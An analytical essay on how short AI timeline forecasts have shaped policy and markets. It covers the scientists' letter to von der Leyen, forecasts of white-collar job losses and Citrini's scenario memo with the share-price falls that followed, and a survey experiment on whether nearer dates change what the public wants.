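The Council published the scientists' letter on 10 November 2025. MLex's *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement* (2025) reports that the first signatories came from Europe, the UK and North America. They worked in cognitive science, psychology, sociology and ethics as well as computer science, according to CADE's *Scientists urge European Commission to retract “unscientific” AI claims*. Within a week more than 200 people had signed.

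A Czech blog post, peberanek's *AI a velká očekávání (4)* (2025), reprints the opening of the letter. The signatories called the forecast "unscientific and inaccurate" and described the executives' claims as "marketing statements driven by profit-motive and ideology". They thought repeating such claims damaged Europe's reputation as a source of reliable knowledge and fed a speculative bubble. Combs (2025), in *Ursula von der Leyen urged to retract AI comments on superintelligence*, reports that they also argued that officials who rely on technology executives may become less able to regulate those executives' companies.

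In the letter, the scientists asked von der Leyen to retract the statement, and asked the Commission to examine AI companies' marketing claims carefully and seek impartial scientific evidence. A spokesperson, quoted in RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*, replied that the Commission was not predicting human-level AI the next year, but saying only that "progress is moving faster than older forecasts suggested". The spokesperson added that planning meant "preparing for different scenarios" and not guessing the future.

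The spokesperson backed away from the forecast without retracting it. "We expect this to happen already next year" is a prediction, whatever the spokesperson called it. But von der Leyen had said that AI would *approach* human reasoning, and some of her critics overstated her claim. MLex summarised it as AI reaching human-level reasoning, and the headline on Combs's article referred to superintelligence, a word that does not appear in the speech.

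### Whether chief executives count as evidence

The signatories had a good case about the sources. Amodei and Altman need investors to pay for computing power, and Huang sells the chips, so all three gain when governments expect powerful AI soon. An official who repeats their forecasts as the Commission's own hides that financial interest from the audience. When she said "some expect" in Paris, listeners at least had a reason to ask who, but her wording in May gave them none.

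Still, Amodei and Altman see their companies' models before the public does. This helps them forecast the next year, as von der Leyen was doing, but helps much less with the next decade. Huang, by contrast, knows most about how many chips his customers are ordering, which is good evidence of what AI companies plan to spend but only indirect evidence of how well their models will reason.

The signatories also set a standard that no forecast could meet. They contrasted the executives' claims with "empirical evidence and formal proof", but nobody can formally prove when a technology will arrive, and the old date of 2050 had not been proven either. The Commission could still have cited better evidence than interviews, such as METR's time-horizon measurements, which were already public. These could not have established a date, but outsiders could have examined them and argued about what they meant.

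Citing a study is not always safer either, and officials still need people who can judge the evidence. In September 2025 the EU's research commissioner, Ekaterina Zaharieva, said that AI could raise patent filings in materials science by almost 40%. Science|Business reported that the figure appeared to come from a paper by a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which had been withdrawn that May after a university investigation. A Commission spokesperson did not deny that this was the source.

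Officials also need stronger evidence for decisions that are harder to reverse. If AI turns out to develop slowly, the money in a flexible budget can be spent on responding to floods or wars instead, but a large programme of data centres is harder to undo. Shrishak and Birhane (2025), who both signed the letter, argue in *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course* that speculation had already influenced decisions that are hard to reverse. They quote the Commission's AI Continent plan, which expects the next generation of models to bring a leap "towards Artificial General Intelligence". They also object to the EU's aim of tripling its data-centre capacity within five to seven years, and point out that data centres already used 22% of Ireland's electricity in 2024.

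The quotation from the AI Continent plan is stronger evidence of belief than von der Leyen's remark because it comes from a policy document. But it does not show that the Commission wants data centres because it expects AGI. A government that expected AI to remain an ordinary business tool could also want them, and could be just as wrong about how much electricity they would use. Shrishak and Birhane are more persuasive about officials' habit of deferring to executives. They describe a speech in which Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, said that machines now surpass people in intelligence and endorsed Huang, without offering evidence.

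Bengio and the computer scientist Stuart Russell signed a different open letter to von der Leyen. According to CERNAI, a research centre at the University of Pavia, it urged her to make full use of the Commission's powers under the EU's AI Act over the riskiest general-purpose models. Scientists who think AGI is close and scientists who think it is hype can therefore agree that Brussels should be tougher on AI companies, even though they disagree about whether the main danger is the technology or the public's belief in it.

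The Commission has since gained other sources of advice. In late 2025 it contracted METR and another testing company, EquiStamp, to build tools that help officials judge the risks of powerful models (The Irish Times, 2026). It also appointed a panel of independent experts, including Bengio, and published their declarations of interest. In July 2026 it set up a team of 38 officials to respond to growing AI risks, according to McNeil's *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (2026). These steps may not have resulted from the letter, since the AI Act had provided for a scientific panel in 2024 and the Commission needed staff and tools to enforce the law anyway.

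Executives still have access to von der Leyen. The Next Web's *Europe’s biggest tech CEOs have formed a standing lobby group* reports that the heads of seven European companies, including the AI developer Mistral, gained direct access to her to press for looser rules and easier mergers. Critics objected that this brought companies too close to policymaking. A request for looser rules is easy to recognise as lobbying, but a chief executive's forecast can be mistaken for neutral expertise.

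### The forecast at the end of 2026

The year von der Leyen named is almost over, and nobody can say for certain whether she was right, because neither she nor the Commission said what would count as the forecast coming true. The word "approach" makes this even harder to judge, since a system that improves from a fifth of human ability to half has approached it.

If human reasoning means working through hard problems in mathematics and programming, she was too cautious, because AI has done more than approach it. AI's gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad came two months after the speech, and within a year Claude was writing most of Anthropic's code.

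The broad reading is harder to settle. People also use reasoning to decide which problems are worth working on, notice when a plan is failing and handle new kinds of situations, and AI's performance varies much more across those abilities. Von der Leyen could have avoided some of this ambiguity by naming a test.

The signatories' charge that the forecast was inaccurate looks much weaker than it did in November 2025, and the Commission's fallback claim, that progress was outpacing older forecasts, has held up well. Their charge that it was unscientific was about how the Commission had reached its view, which was by relying on interested parties. Later progress in AI cannot refute that charge, even if the forecast comes true.

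### Five scenarios instead of one date

When the spokesperson talked of preparing for different scenarios, the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, had already written five. It based them on whether AI that automates research drives rapid progress or progress levels off, and on whether a single dominant actor controls advanced AI or many compete. Each scenario has two endings and a list of assumptions, so a reader who doubts the story can see which premise to reject.

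In the "Plateau" scenario, companies run short of good training data, AI agents stay unreliable on long tasks, and investors lose patience. A leading company then bets its future on one enormous training run. In the first ending, the run disappoints and AI shares crash, but cheap open models spread and AI becomes a useful everyday tool by 2029. In the second, the run succeeds and a rival releases a similar model for anyone to download. By December 2027, outsiders have removed its safeguards. A wave of automated hacking follows, and governments hurriedly ban the open publication of the largest models.

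An official can use the two endings to test a policy. Von der Leyen told the Paris summit that open source was a distinctive strength of European AI. Support for open models turns out well in the first ending and contributes to a disaster in the second, so anyone who favours it should also plan for misuse. The official can reach that conclusion without deciding when AI will match human reasoning. Von der Leyen's case for a flexible budget would have passed the same test, and she would not have had to defend a date.

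Scenarios have weaknesses too. When they come without probabilities, officials may choose the one that suits the policy they already prefer. This set is also not neutral, since the Centre for Future Generations tells readers that futures without disruption are unlikely. Details go out of date as well. In "Plateau", a shortage of investment holds back larger models by late 2026, but the investment boom had actually continued. That gives officials a reason to put less weight on this scenario, though it does not discredit the other four.

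There is little evidence about whether officials in Brussels have used the scenarios. The scenarios' ten endings are hard to fit into a speech, whereas von der Leyen needed two sentences to bring a short timeline to the attention of people who work on the EU budget. She didn't qualify those sentences, which made them easy to attack but also easy to repeat.

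## Forecasts of sudden job losses and the reaction of markets and economists

Three forecasts in 2025 and 2026 concerned people's jobs and savings. In May 2025 Dario Amodei of Anthropic warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within five years. In February 2026 Matt Shumer, who runs an AI company, told a huge audience that AI had taken over the technical part of his work and would soon threaten their jobs. Twelve days later Citrini Research, a small investment research firm, published a fictional memo from June 2028 in which mass layoffs have wrecked the American economy. Several companies named in the memo lost 6 to 9% of their market value the next day, although tariffs and new AI products were also pushing share prices down.

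### Amodei's warning about entry-level work

Amodei said in an interview for Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), published on 28 May, that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% in one to five years, or between May 2026 and May 2030. He gave no probability. The American labour force is about 170 million people, so 10% unemployment would mean roughly 17 million out of work, compared with about 7 million at the 4.3% rate of early 2026.

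Axios described how job losses might build up. Companies would stop creating jobs, then stop replacing people who leave, and only then replace their remaining workers with AI agents. The early stages involve no layoffs, so the public would notice late, and graduates looking for work would suffer first.

Amodei wanted his warning about job losses to alarm officials and other AI companies into preparing. *The Coming White Collar Unemployment Wave* (Harrison, 2025) lists *The New York Times*, *Time* and the *Financial Times* among the outlets that repeated it that week. Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser with a popular podcast, told Axios that lost jobs would be a major issue in the 2028 presidential campaign. Critics accused Amodei of hype, and he had spent the day on stage promoting his company's coding model. He replied that sceptics should ask themselves, "what if they're right?"

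He also proposed a "token tax", which would give the government perhaps 3% of the revenue AI companies earn when people use their models. A chief executive who asks for a tax on his own company is probably sincere, but the tax is small compared with the problem. Axios wrote that it could raise trillions of dollars. Raising even $1 trillion a year at 3% would require AI companies to earn about $33 trillion a year, roughly the annual output of the whole American economy.

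According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*, Amodei changed his account of jobs within a year of his forecast. In July 2026 Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, argued that AI had caused no material rise in American unemployment. Fortune (2026) described a sharp tension between the two men. They can both be right, because McCrory was describing the past and Amodei was forecasting a period that runs until 2030, but McCrory's finding does rule out the earliest date in Amodei's range.

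### Shumer's essay for people outside the industry

Shumer posted "Something Big Is Happening" on X on 10 February 2026. It had 73 million views two days later, according to *Guy Who Wrote Viral AI Post Wasn't Trying to Scare You* (2026), which cautioned that X's counts are not always reliable. Wikipedia's *Something Big Is Happening* puts the reported total at more than 80 million. Many viewers may have only scrolled past the post, so the figure is not comparable with the nearly one million visits to *AI 2027*'s website.

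Shumer's (2026) essay *Something Big Is Happening* is mostly personal testimony. He describes telling an AI in plain English what he wants built, leaving for hours and returning to find the work done better than he could have done it. He supports this with METR's finding that the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every four to seven months. An episode of the podcast Ctrl AI Profit, also titled *Something Big Is Happening*, highlights the essay's nearest date, 2026 or 2027, for AI that is "substantially smarter than almost all humans".

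In the version that Fortune republished as *Something big is happening in AI* (2026), Shumer begins by asking readers to remember February 2020, when stockpiling toilet paper looked eccentric, three weeks before the pandemic changed everything. Aschenbrenner had also used the pandemic as a comparison, to predict that the mood among officials would change. The comparison is effective because everyone remembers being wrong about the pandemic, but people forget the many alarms that were overblown. Employers also have to decide to use AI, while a virus spreads without anyone's permission. Shumer's own experience is a poor guide to how soon employers will do so, because he writes software, which is the work AI does best.

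Chilson and Frazier (2026), in *Something big is happening in AI*, agreed with Shumer that AI can complete long, complex tasks at record speed, but called the rest of his essay irresponsible and unproductive. Shumer told CNBC that his "core message" was that working people should start using and experimenting with AI. Brown, in *AI Industry's Big Flaw*, likewise described the essay as a rallying cry for people who don't know "a Claude from a Codex". The advice is sensible for individuals and also suits Shumer, who runs an AI company, but it included no recommendations for officials.

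### Citrini's spiral

Citrini Research published *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026) on Sunday 22 February. Citrini's founder, James van Geelen, wrote it with the investor Alap Shah. Van Geelen is the top finance writer on the newsletter platform Substack, according to Fortune (2026). The paper is addressed to other investors and takes the form of the memos they read every day. It describes what its preface calls "a scenario, not a prediction", in which unemployment reaches 10.2% by the end of June 2028 and the S&P 500 index of large American companies is 38% below its October 2026 peak.

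In the scenario, the trouble starts in software. By mid-2026, AI coding tools are so good that corporate customers can threaten to build their own versions of the products they rent, and one buyer uses this threat to get a 30% discount. ServiceNow, a real company that charges for its software by the user, also loses revenue because clients that cut 15% of their staff cancel 15% of their licences. ServiceNow then lays off 15% of its own staff and spends the savings on AI.

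Other industries that employ office workers go through the same steps. A company lays people off because AI can do their work. Those people spend less, so other companies sell less. These companies then protect their profits by replacing more of their own staff with AI. Citrini calls this a feedback loop "with no natural brake".

Weak sales normally lead companies to invest less in everything, including AI. In Citrini's account, a slump instead makes companies buy more AI because it saves them money. Citrini gives the example of a company that used to spend $100 million on employees and $5 million on AI, and now spends $70 million on employees and $20 million on AI. The company's AI budget has quadrupled, but its total costs have fallen from $105 million to $90 million.

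Office workers are central to the memo's scenario because they do so much of the spending. According to the memo, the top 10% of earners account for more than half of American consumer spending, and a 2% fall in white-collar employment reduces discretionary spending by 3 to 4%. The memo's other figures only partly explain that effect. White-collar workers account for about 75% of discretionary spending in the memo, so if 2% of them stopped such spending altogether, the total would fall by only 1.5%. The rest would have to come from unusually well-paid people losing their jobs, or from frightened colleagues saving more. Citrini describes both.

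In the scenario, savings hide the damage for two or three quarters. Displaced workers then take worse jobs, which pushes down wages in those jobs too. One former product manager goes from earning $180,000 to making $45,000 driving for Uber. Consumers' AI agents compare every delivery app and avoid card fees, which ruins the business of middlemen such as DoorDash and American Express.

In Citrini's memo, the losses eventually reach lenders. Private investment funds have lent heavily to software companies, assuming customers would keep renewing their subscriptions, and life insurers have put households' savings into those loans. After a crash in November 2027, investors ask whether well-paid professionals can still repay their share of $13 trillion in mortgages. The government collects less tax just as more people need help. In the final part, Congress argues over a tax on AI computing, and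 Citrini explains that lower interest rates can't make human skills scarce again.

### What fell on 23 February

Michael Burry, famous for betting against American mortgages before the 2008 crash, shared the memo and added, "And you think I'm bearish." The memo had 16 million views on X by the end of Monday, the first trading day after publication, according to *The 2035 Global Intelligence Crisis*, by the newsletter writer Linas. The newsletter Baseline Crypto later put the total at over 22 million.

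The S&P 500 fell 1.04% that Monday, and the Dow Jones index of 30 large companies fell 1.66%. The table lists some of the larger falls reported by CNN (Towfighi, *Dow tumbles more than 800 points*) and the Associated Press (Choe, 2026, *Stocks drop after Trump ramps up new tariffs*).

| Company | Fall on 23 February | Reported connection |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 13.2% | Anthropic's post about updating old IBM software |
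| CrowdStrike | 9.8% | Anthropic's new tool for finding security flaws |
| AppLovin | 9.1% | Fear of AI competition in software |
| KKR, an investment firm | 8.9% | Named in Citrini's memo |
| American Express | 7.2% | Named in Citrini's memo |
| DoorDash | 6.6% | Named in Citrini's memo |
| United Airlines | 5.2% | A snowstorm in the Northeast |
| Blue Owl Capital, a lender | 3.4% | Loans to threatened software companies |

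IBM's one-day fall was its largest since 2000. Reuters' *IBM posts steepest daily drop since 2000* (2026) attributes it to Anthropic's announcement that Claude could help modernise COBOL, an old programming language that banks and governments still run on IBM machines. IBM and American Express are both in the Dow, which helps explain why the Dow fell further than the broader index.

Investors were also worried about trade policy, private lending and a possible conflict with Iran. The Supreme Court had struck down President Trump's main tariffs on Friday, and he announced a 10% replacement the same day and raised it to 15% on Saturday. Choe's report covers the tariffs and the falls in software shares without mentioning Citrini. Adam Crisafulli, an analyst quoted in CBS News' *Dow slides nearly 800 points as AI and tariff risks rattle investors*, thought AI was the main reason for the morning's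 fall, but Anthropic's two products could account for much of AI's effect. For weeks, investors had been selling shares such as AppLovin, which had lost 43.5% of its value since the start of the year, and Blue Owl, which had lost 30.1%.

The fall in DoorDash's share price is the best evidence that the memo moved prices. The stock fell six times as far as the market on the first trading day after Citrini described the company's ruin, and neither CNN nor the Associated Press gave another reason. KKR's fall is weaker evidence because there were already worries about private lending. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn't Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) said this might be the first market dip "partly caused by a self-published work of fiction". The *Financial Times*, quoted by Fortune (2026), was more doubtful and described an expensive market "looking for an excuse to fall".

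The size of the fall also shows that few investors believed the whole scenario. A 38% drop from a peak of about 8,000 would take the S&P 500 to roughly 4,960, or 28% below its level before that Monday. If the entire 1.04% fall had come from investors taking the scenario more seriously, the probability they gave it would have risen by less than 4 percentage points.

### Where the lost wages would go

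The economist Paul Krugman, in *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, compared the episode to Orson Welles's 1938 radio play about a Martian invasion, which frightened Americans who were already on edge. He accepted that AI might destroy whole industries, as streaming destroyed video rental, but denied that this would shrink the economy. If AI makes goods and services cheaper, he argued, people who keep their jobs can afford more, and their extra spending makes up for what displaced workers no longer spend. He couldn't think of a case of such disruption causing a financial crisis, and said the 1990s technology boom led to a recession only when it ended.

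Others objected along similar lines. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*, reported that the trading firm Citadel Securities blamed ignorance of macroeconomic fundamentals. Linas calculated that for the forecast to come true, the economy would have to change 10 to 12 times as fast as it ever has, and every force that might counteract the slump would have to fail at once.

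Citrini's example helps to test Krugman's argument. In it, a company cuts its payroll by $30 million, pays $15 million of that to AI suppliers and keeps the rest. Suppose that the workers who lost their wages spend $27 million less, and that the AI suppliers spend everything they receive on chips, electricity and staff. If the company keeps its savings as profit and its shareholders spend a fifth of them, total spending falls by $9 million. If competition forces the company to pass the savings on in lower prices, and customers spend nine-tenths of the money this saves them, total spending rises by $1.5 million. I invented those proportions, but they show that the result depends on who gets the savings and what they do with them.

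Prices fall in the scenario Citrini's memo describes. Estate agents' commissions drop from at least 2.5% to under 1%, which would save the buyer of a $500,000 home more than $7,500. Card fees and delivery charges collapse too. The memo treats these changes mainly as losses to companies and hardly counts what their customers gain.

Citrini's best reply to Krugman concerns debt. Krugman allowed one exception to his argument, though he saw no evidence for it. The people and companies that lose from AI might owe so much that they have to cut their spending by more than the winners increase theirs. Citrini's chapters on mortgages and software loans describe this situation, but large debts alone do not show that AI's losers owe more than its winners. A central bank could also respond to a collapse in spending by cutting interest rates, and falling prices would give it room to do so.

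Even if Krugman is right, displaced workers could still fare badly. In early nineteenth-century Britain, output per worker grew for decades while wages barely rose. Owners reinvested much of their profit, so the economy kept growing instead of spiraling downward, but many workers waited a generation to benefit.

### The 2026 employment evidence

Employment data from 2026 fit the early stages of Amodei's forecast better than they fit Citrini's collapse. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, August 2026) found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. *Generative AI* (Banque de France, October 2026) found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, with no discernible fall in total headcount. This is consistent with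 companies hiring fewer beginners but keeping their existing staff. Statistics Canada, however, found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, according to *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (Head Topics, November 2026). Youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, so something else may explain part of the decline. None of these results comes close to the loss of half of all entry-level jobs, but Amodei's forecast period has more than three years left, and the recession in Citrini's scenario does not begin until 2027.

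### How officials and the authors responded

Pierre Yared, acting chair of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, called Citrini's memo "science fiction" (Deep News, *White House Economist Dismisses AI Doomsday Report*) in answer to a question from Bloomberg (PYMNTS, *White House Economist Rejects AI Doomsday Fears*). Christopher Waller, a Federal Reserve governor, also thought Citrini exaggerated the effect on jobs (Wallstreetcn, *Federal Reserve Governor warns*, 2026). He granted that AI could feel "unsettling" to workers but expected people to use it to become more productive (Allwork.Space, *Fed's Waller Calls AI "Unsettling" For Workers*, 2026).

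Another governor, Lisa Cook, was more worried. Bloomberg's *Cook Says Fed May Not Be Able to Counter AI-Driven Job Loss* (2026) quotes her warning, two days after the memo appeared, that lower interest rates might not reduce unemployment caused by AI without also raising inflation. Citrini made a similar point about interest rates, but its scenario assumed that spending had collapsed, while Cook's assumed that the economy was still growing strongly. She also noted that layoffs remained low, and thought AI might take five to ten years to show up in economy-wide productivity statistics (CPA Practice Advisor's *Cook Says Fed May Not Be Able to Counter AI-Driven Job Loss*).

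Five days before the Citrini memo appeared, a third Federal Reserve governor, Michael Barr, had described a possible "jobless boom" that would leave many workers "essentially unemployable" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *AI doomsday where many workers are 'essentially unemployable' is totally possible*).

Van Geelen said he had not expected the memo to cause a sell-off. In Bloomberg's *Citrini Report Author Maps Out Playbook for Dealing With AI* (2026), Shah used the attention to call on governments to tax windfall gains from AI and use the money to cushion job losses. He also described a milder scenario in which companies cut 5% of white-collar workers. By April Citrini was joking that it received death threats, "only semi-credible ones", over its hypothetical scenarios.

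### Lost jobs and lost control as subjects for officials

Officials responded much faster to Citrini than to *AI 2027*. Yared and Waller commented within two days, whereas seven weeks passed before Vance said in an interview that he had read the earlier scenario. The law requires the Federal Reserve to pursue maximum employment, so its governors must pay attention to job losses, but no comparable institution has a duty to prevent people from losing control of AI. The contrast also fits Schiff's finding that public attention to AI influenced legislators when it concerned the economy.

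The fall in share prices may matter more than the subject, because it gave reporters a reason to demand an answer. Amodei's warning had not moved markets, and Axios complained at the time that lawmakers either did not understand the danger or did not believe in it. A week earlier, Vance had told Douthat that he expected slow change.

Officials have been quicker to comment, but this has not led to stronger measures. Lee (2026) reports that in May 2026 the White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett said there was no sign in the data "that anyone is losing a job because of AI", although a large task force was studying the question. A month later Nathaniel Persily of Stanford Law School told The Atlantic that no country seemed to have a thought-out plan for AI's effects on the workforce. The administration did more about security, but officials could already see that danger because AI systems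 could hack real targets, while mass unemployment was still only a forecast.

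## A survey experiment on whether a nearer date changes what the public wants

In March 2024 the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang told different groups of Americans that AI would threaten jobs by 2026, 2030 or 2060. People who read any of these forecasts became somewhat more concerned about technological unemployment. A nearer date generally did not add to their concern, and none of the forecasts changed which policies they supported. The experiment offers little support to forecasters who hope that an early date will make the public demand action, although it tested one short text about jobs and could have missed small effects.

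### Why a nearer date might matter

Menon and Zhang drew on construal level theory, developed by the psychologists Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman, according to which people picture distant events abstractly and near events concretely. A worker who hears that AI may replace her in 36 years may think only about "the future of work". If the date is two years away, she should start to think about her rent, and her worry should make her keener on government help.

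*The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) lists space, social connection and likelihood as kinds of distance alongside time, so an event also feels remote if it is abroad, involves strangers or seems unlikely. An early date brings an event closer in time but can make it seem less likely. Someone who thinks AI cannot replace nurses within two years may find a forecast for 2026 more remote than one for 2060.

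Zhang had looked for such effects before and found little. In a 2018 survey with Allan Dafoe, described in GovAI's *Trend across time*, she asked Americans whether automation and AI would create more jobs than they eliminated. Randomly chosen groups were asked about the next 10, 20 or 50 years, or no particular period. More people disagreed than agreed, and the period made no significant difference. She then ran three experiments in which she told people about workplace automation. According to Berkman Klein Center's *No rage against machines* (2019), this did not increase their support for policies that would prepare workers for it.

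### The texts and the questions

Menon and Zhang randomly divided 2,440 survey respondents into four groups. Three groups read a short text in which experts predicted that advances in machine learning and robotics could replace workers in many professions, including software engineers, legal clerks, teachers and nurses. Menon and Zhang called this "transformative AI" and gave each of the three groups a different year for its arrival. The fourth group, the control, received no timeline.

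In UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), respondents then estimated when AI would automate their own jobs and other people's, and said how confident they were in those estimates. They also rated their worry about job loss and said whether they supported several policies, including retraining for workers, limits on automation, more money for AI research and a universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone, whether or not they work).

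Comparing all three forecast groups with the control group measures the effect of reading a forecast at all. Comparing the 2026 group with the 2060 group measures the effect of the date, because the texts were otherwise identical.

### The effect of a forecast and the effect of its date

Reading any forecast had a modest effect on concern. Menon and Zhang report that the three texts together increased concern about technological unemployment but did not affect policy preferences, according to the abstract of their *Journal of Politics* article, reproduced in UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025). The abstract does not give the size of the increase.

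The date made no general difference. Shorter timelines did not increase concern about job loss or support for a basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining. The university's news article mentions slightly greater anxiety among people who read shorter timelines, but any difference was too small to distinguish reliably from chance.

When Menon and Zhang compared each forecast with the control group separately, only the 2060 text significantly increased worry about job loss. This seems backwards, because someone who was 45 when they took the survey will be 81 in 2060 and has little reason to fear for their own job then. Menon and Zhang suggest that readers may have found the distant date more credible.

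That explanation is plausible, but the result does not show that the 2060 text worried people more than the 2026 text. Suppose the 2060 text raised worry by 0.13 standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers vary, and the 2026 text raised it by 0.09. With about 610 people in each group, an increase must exceed roughly 0.11 to be statistically significant, so only the 2060 text's effect would qualify. But the two effects would differ by only 0.04, which chance could easily produce.

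Menon and Zhang also found that reading the forecasts barely changed when people expected job losses. Readers predicted automation somewhat sooner, but UC Merced describes their expectations as essentially stable. The experiment therefore tested the effect of hearing a nearer date but could not show the effect of believing it, because few readers seem to have been convinced. Someone who became convinced that AI would take their job within two years might still want very different policies.

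The result is still useful to forecasters who want public support, since they too can only tell people a date and hope to be believed. In this experiment, the earliest date did not increase support for any policy. An early date can also backfire if it passes or is pushed back, as the reported anger of White House adviser Sriram Krishnan at the revised dates of *AI 2027* suggests. A forecaster who expects AGI soon should still say so, because officials need a date for planning whether or not it persuades anyone.

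### What people expected before anyone told them a date

Readers may have disregarded the forecasts because they already had expectations. Survey estimates of those expectations vary widely, largely because researchers asked the question in different ways.

Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2024) report the shortest public timelines in *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds*. They run the AI, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey for the Sentience Institute, a research group that studies attitudes to AI and animals. Between May and July 2023, they asked a nationally representative sample of 1,099 American adults how many years away they thought several kinds of AI were. The median answer was two years for AGI and five years for both human-level AI and superintelligence. That puts AGI in 2025, earlier than Aschenbrenner or Kokotajlo expected it.

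These medians exclude everyone who answered that the event would never happen, which makes them earlier. Anthis and colleagues also did not define the terms, so respondents had to interpret them for themselves. Sentience Institute's *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* says this was deliberate, to record what the public understood by the words. But people who expect AGI three years before human-level AI cannot mean by "AGI" what most forecasters mean. Many may have been thinking of something like a better ChatGPT.

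The wording of the question also matters, because asking "how many years from now" encourages people to give a number even if they doubt that the event will happen. In another part of the survey, Anthis and colleagues asked how many years it would be until AI was sentient, meaning able to have good and bad experiences, and 10% chose "never". When they asked the same sample whether AI could *ever* be sentient, 24% said no and another 38% were unsure.

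The Swedish researchers Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza (2025) asked the questions in the opposite order in *When Will AI Transform Society?* and got much more sceptical answers. They surveyed 1,026 adults between June and October 2024, first asking whether AI would lead to a given development, then asking for a date only from those who said yes. The table groups their results.

| Development | Within 5 years | In 6 to 10 years | Later | Never |
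|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major medical breakthroughs | 22% | 35% | 25% | 17% |
| Major deterioration of democracy | 13% | 15% | 11% | 61% |
| Major increase in unemployment | 9% | 19% | 13% | 59% |
| AI doing all jobs as well as people | 5% | 8% | 15% | 72% |
| Superintelligence beyond human control | 3% | 6% | 25% | 66% |

Only about one Swede in twenty expected AI that could do every job to arrive soon, and most thought it would never exist. Among those who did expect it, the median answer was 11 to 15 years. Only about a fifth of them chose more than 20 years, although Fors Connolly and colleagues summarise expectations that way. Even without the people who said "never", whom Anthis and colleagues also left out, the Swedish timeline is several times longer than the American one.

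The respondents' nationality may explain some of this gap, but the definition probably explains more. "All types of jobs" includes plumbing and surgery, which "AGI" does not have to cover. AI researchers' forecasts also depend on wording. Fors Connolly and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 2,778 researchers gave a 50% chance that machines could outperform people at every task by 2047, but gave the same chance of every occupation being fully automated by 2116. The Swedish survey also had a response rate of 25%, and people interested in AI may have been more willing to answer it.

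More recent surveys suggest that people change such expectations slowly. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a panel forecast when AI would reach an 80% time horizon of eight hours on METR's tests. The median date was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2037 among members of the public. The public and the experts were much closer on the time horizon they expected at the end of 2026, at 3 and 3.4 hours, so they disagreed mostly about progress after that. The panel also rated AI's likely importance by 2040 on a ten-point scale, in the summer of 2025 and again in the spring of 2026. Over those nine months the average rose by 0.39 points among superforecasters and by only 0.07 among the public.

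People can forecast late dates and still feel unsafe. Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026) found in *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears* that American workers, on average, saw a 20% chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years. If that were accurate, one worker in five would lose their job, which is at least as alarming as Amodei's warning about office work. The average could reflect a few very frightened people among many calm ones, but it suggests that a forecast of job losses is no longer news to much of the public.

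Sentience Institute argued from its own results that policymakers should expect more support for AI laws if people think AGI, human-level AI or superintelligence will arrive within five years. The AIMS respondents did expect early dates and strongly support restrictions. In 2023, 71% favoured government regulation to slow AI development and 63% favoured a ban on AGI smarter than people. But they may have wanted restrictions for reasons unrelated to the dates, such as distrust of technology companies. Menon and Zhang's random assignment is a better test of cause. Their result doesn't support the argument, but it doesn't refute it either, because their readers' expectations stayed roughly the same.

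Support for restrictions was also less firm than the 71% figure suggests. When the survey asked whether people opposed the same regulation, 37% said they did, although no more than 29% could have if everyone had answered consistently. If wording alone can change answers that much, a small effect of a forecast's date would be hard to detect.

### What the experiment could detect

Researchers conventionally want an experiment to have 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of finding an effect that really exists. For a comparison of two groups, the smallest difference that meets this standard, in standard deviations, is approximately:

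2.8 × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of people in the two groups. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, the usual threshold for statistical significance, and 0.84, the extra margin needed for 80% power.

If Menon and Zhang's four groups were equal, each had 610 people, and the smallest difference the researchers could reliably detect between two dates was 0.16 standard deviations, or about 8 percentage points for a policy that half the respondents support. Groups of 560 and 660 would give almost the same figure. The researchers could detect a somewhat smaller difference between all three forecasts combined and the control group, about 0.13 standard deviations or 6 to 7 points, because the combined forecast groups had 1,830 people.

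The experiment is therefore good evidence against a large effect. If an earlier date had raised support for retraining programmes from 50% to 60%, Menon and Zhang would almost certainly have noticed. They could easily have missed a change of 3 points, which would matter in a close vote. To detect a difference of 0.1 standard deviations between two dates, they would have needed about 1,570 people per group, or nearly 6,300 in all.

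### One text in March 2024

Menon and Zhang's respondents read one short text once. Someone who follows the news hears a forecast many times, from people they trust and people they don't, and may come to believe it gradually. Menon and Zhang acknowledge that they could not track changes in individuals' views over time. They also did not test how credible respondents found the experts, or what respondents thought AI would do for the economy as a whole, although either could explain why the date had so little effect.

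The experiment's text was about jobs. This made the subject easy to understand, but the policies in the survey would suit a gradual loss of work as well as a sudden one. Retraining, for example, is a sensible response to automation whether it comes in 2030 or 2060. A pause in AI development or an emergency inspection regime makes sense mainly if the danger is near, so the date might matter more to people's views of those measures. The experiment cannot show whether a nearer date would change what people want done about loss of control.

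The survey's timing is another reason for caution, because respondents answered three months before Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness* and almost two years before Citrini's memo. In early 2024, AI that could replace software engineers within two years may have sounded absurd. People hearing a forecast for 2028 in late 2026 would have seen much more of the technology. The polls of autumn 2026 measured opinion after those changes, but they cannot isolate the effect of a forecast's date.

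### A larger experiment on the message instead of the date

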